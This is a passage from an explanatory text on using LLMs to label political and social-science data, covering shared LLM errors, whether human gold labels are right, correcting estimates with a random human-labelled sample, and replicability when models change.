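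Stolwijk and colleagues used simulations to find out whether the models shared a bias or merely made random errors. They created four sets of 20 artificial annotators, each about 85% accurate:

1. In the first set, each annotator copied the human labels and flipped a random 15% of them. If errors were this independent, all 20 annotators would match the coders on only about 4% of replies (0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times). The real LLMs all matched on about 20%. But at least 13 of the artificial annotators matched the coders on nearly every reply, while at least 13 of the LLMs did so on only about 80%.
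2. Perhaps some replies were simply easy. The second set made no errors on the 20% of replies where all the LLMs had matched the coders, and made all its errors on the others. This reproduced the full agreement on easy replies, but it still predicted far more agreement with the coders on the rest than the LLMs showed.
3. The third set started from the label that most LLMs had chosen, instead of the human label, and added random errors. It predicted too little full agreement with the coders.
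4. The fourth set also started from the LLMs' most common label but made no errors on the easy replies. It fitted the real pattern best.

The LLMs agreed with one another more than with the coders, except on easy replies. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because four of the five prompts were versions of the same codebook and each model appears five times. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found similar overlap among newer models from different developers. On the congressional tweets, two LLM set-ups shared, on average, 52% of the errors that either made, while an LLM and RoBERTa shared only 24%. Unrelated errors would give about 13%. The five best LLM set-ups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly.

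A majority vote among LLMs therefore may not remove their bias. A fine-tuned encoder is a more useful check than another LLM because it makes different mistakes, though the LLMs would outnumber it in a simple vote.

Choosing the model with the best F1 didn't help either, because F1 had no significant relationship across all the categories in the YouTube study with how far a model's result differed from the human one. For rationality, models with a higher F1 were further off. Only the prompts based on another team's codebook gave results that did not differ significantly from the human correlation, and one of these prompts had an accuracy of 45%. With only 20 related combinations, this is weak evidence that a high F1 causes bias, but it shows that F1 can fail to detect it.

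### Are the human labels right?

These studies count a label that differs from the human one as an error. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) dispute this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, working independently of one another and using the same codebooks as 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

In the seven studies where the three human coders agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest LLM reached 0.47 to 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same LLMs reached 0.29 to 0.44 with the humans. The LLMs disagreed with one another most on the texts that the humans disagreed about. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64 and made most of the newer LLMs agree more with the humans.

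This is good evidence that some apparent model errors are gaps in the codebook, but weaker evidence that LLM labels are safe to use in a comparison. The coders had no joint training, so a trained team might have agreed more. Equal agreement also doesn't mean equal bias, because two annotators can disagree with a third equally often while one errs at random and the other always errs against the same party. Nakamura, Tan and Yean did not test whether the LLMs' labels changed the original studies' findings.

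Ambiguity also can't fully explain Baumann and colleagues' results, because they removed texts on which annotators disagreed, wherever they had more than one annotation.

### Correcting a result with a random sample

A researcher can correct a biased result without finding out why the classifier is biased. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. The classifier labels the whole collection, people label a random sample of it, and the errors in the sample show how far to adjust the total. Each text gets an adjusted label:

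adjusted label = predicted label + (sampled / sampling probability) × (human label − predicted label)

Here "sampled" is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. A text outside the sample keeps its predicted label. If people label 4% of the collection, each text in the sample stands for 25 texts, so the formula multiplies any error in its predicted label by 25.

The formula works because the two parts containing the prediction cancel out on average. Suppose chance alone decides which texts people label. The average value of "sampled" then equals the sampling probability, so dividing one by the other gives 1. The average adjusted label is

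predicted label + 1 × (human label − predicted label) = human label.

This derivation holds for a classifier of any accuracy, size or design, but it requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. The method fails if researchers pick the newest or most interesting posts to label by hand.

An invented example shows how it works. An LLM labels 10,000 comments and flags 3,000 as hateful, or 30%. People label a random 400 of them, so the sampling probability is 0.04. They find 86 hateful comments. The LLM flagged 76 of these, missed 10, and wrongly flagged 52 harmless ones. The adjusted labels add up to

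3,000 + 25 × (10 − 52) = 1,950,

so the corrected share is 19.5%.

The uncertainty comes from the spread of the adjusted labels. Most are 0 or 1, but each wrongly flagged comment in the sample has a value of 1 − 25 = −24, and each missed one has a value of 25. The standard deviation of all the adjusted labels is 1.97. Dividing by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.0197, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.9 percentage points.

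Now suppose a small fine-tuned model labels the same comments. It flags 2,100 of them, and in the hand-labelled sample it misses 9 hateful comments and wrongly flags 11 harmless ones. Its corrected total is 2,100 + 25 × (9 − 11) = 2,050. The results compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, uncorrected | 30.0% | ±0.9 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 21.5% | ±4.0 points |
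| LLM, corrected | 19.5% | ±3.9 points |
| Small model, corrected | 20.5% | ±2.3 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise but is probably the furthest from what the annotators would have found. The correction works for both models, but the small model gives a narrower range because it is right on 95% of the sample, compared with 84.5% for the LLM. If their error rates were swapped, the LLM would give the narrower range. In this example, the LLM's labels add about as much information as 35 extra human labels, and the small model's labels add about as much as 840.

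A team may want to use the same human labels to train the small model and to correct for its errors. Because a model can partly memorise its training examples, its errors on those examples would look too rare. The team therefore has to divide the labelled texts into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained only on the others. Egami and colleagues include this step in their method, which also trains a model to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other information about the text.

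For a comparison between groups, the adjusted labels replace the ordinary ones in the regression. In Egami and colleagues' simulation, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time, although the labels were 90% accurate. They also tested the correction on real datasets with 100 human labels each. These are the average errors in estimated shares and how often the 95% intervals contained the true share:

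| Task | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | Intervals correct, uncorrected | Intervals correct, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 9.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% |
| Toxicity | 34.8 points | 0.0 points | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech | 9.8 points | 0.1 points | 17.4% | 94.1% |

These errors are averages over many repeated samples. A single corrected estimate was typically still 4 to 5 points off, because 100 labels is a small sample. The correction doesn't depend on false alarms and misses cancelling out, as they did for Zephyr on one set of hateful tweets.

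### The annotators' views and missed effects

The corrected estimate approximates what these annotators would have found if they had labelled the whole collection. If they over-flag African American English, as Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done, the corrected estimate will have the same bias. Likewise, correcting an LLM towards an IHRA-based gold standard gives an estimate of how much antisemitism there is under the IHRA definition.

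Nakamura, Tan and Yean propose reporting a range when some texts have no clearly right label. If 14% of comments are clearly hateful and another 10% are ambiguous, the share of hateful comments is between 14% and 24%, depending on how the ambiguous ones are counted. Researchers judge which texts are ambiguous in a random sample, use disagreement among LLMs to estimate ambiguity in the rest, and correct that estimate with the same formula. The range can be too wide to be useful, but it shows readers that some labels are disputed.

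In Baumann and colleagues' tests, corrections greatly reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5%, but they also missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mix of human and LLM labels did. A few hundred human labels aren't enough to detect small differences, however many machine labels are added. Not all of the extra misses are a real loss, because uncorrected labels get some differences right only by luck.

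A poor classifier can even make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. In the invented example, this would happen if the classifier mislabelled more than roughly 17% of comments. It happened with the congressional tweets when people labelled 10% of them. These are the widths of the 95% intervals for the difference between the parties:

| Labels used | Width of the interval |
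|---|---|
| Worst LLM, corrected | 46 points |
| Best LLM, corrected | 30 points |
| The 10% of human labels alone | 25 points |
| All human labels | 8 points |

Combining three open LLMs did about as well as the human labels alone, so on this task, with this budget, the LLMs added cost without improving precision. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that using 1,000 human labels and no LLM reduced the overall risk to about 20%, better on average than any method that included an LLM.

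A strong LLM still helped when there were very few human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend combining open LLMs and correcting their labels when a team can label only a little data, and fine-tuning RoBERTa and correcting its labels when the team can label more.

### When the model changes

A published result may also become impossible to check because the model has changed or disappeared. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera distinguish replicability, getting the same result from the same data and model, from robustness, getting a similar result with another reasonable model. Closed LLMs can fail on both. Developers withdraw old versions, and some model names, such as those ending in "latest", refer to whatever version is current. The chapter describes a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels changed enough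 to affect estimates and their statistical significance. Labels from an open Llama model they ran on their own computers varied less than those from human coders.

Saving the model solves much of this problem. A fine-tuned encoder gives a text the same label every time if the weights and software stay the same, and a team can publish the weights. Training it again on a different part of the data can change its score, for instance from 0.81 to 0.90, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend repeating the training and reporting the average and spread. For LLMs, they recommend repeated runs and treat a replication as successful if it falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations. Three runs of Gemma 4 on one task gave F1 scores between 0.512 and 0.514, but a model can be this consistent and still be biased.

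The statistical correction still works if a developer updates an LLM halfway through a project, as long as the random sample covers the whole collection and the team compares each human label with the LLM label it used.

New model versions can also help guard against selective reporting. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to their analysis before the next model comes out and then run it on that model. Researchers can't test prompts on an unreleased model, so they can't choose the prompt that gives the result they want.
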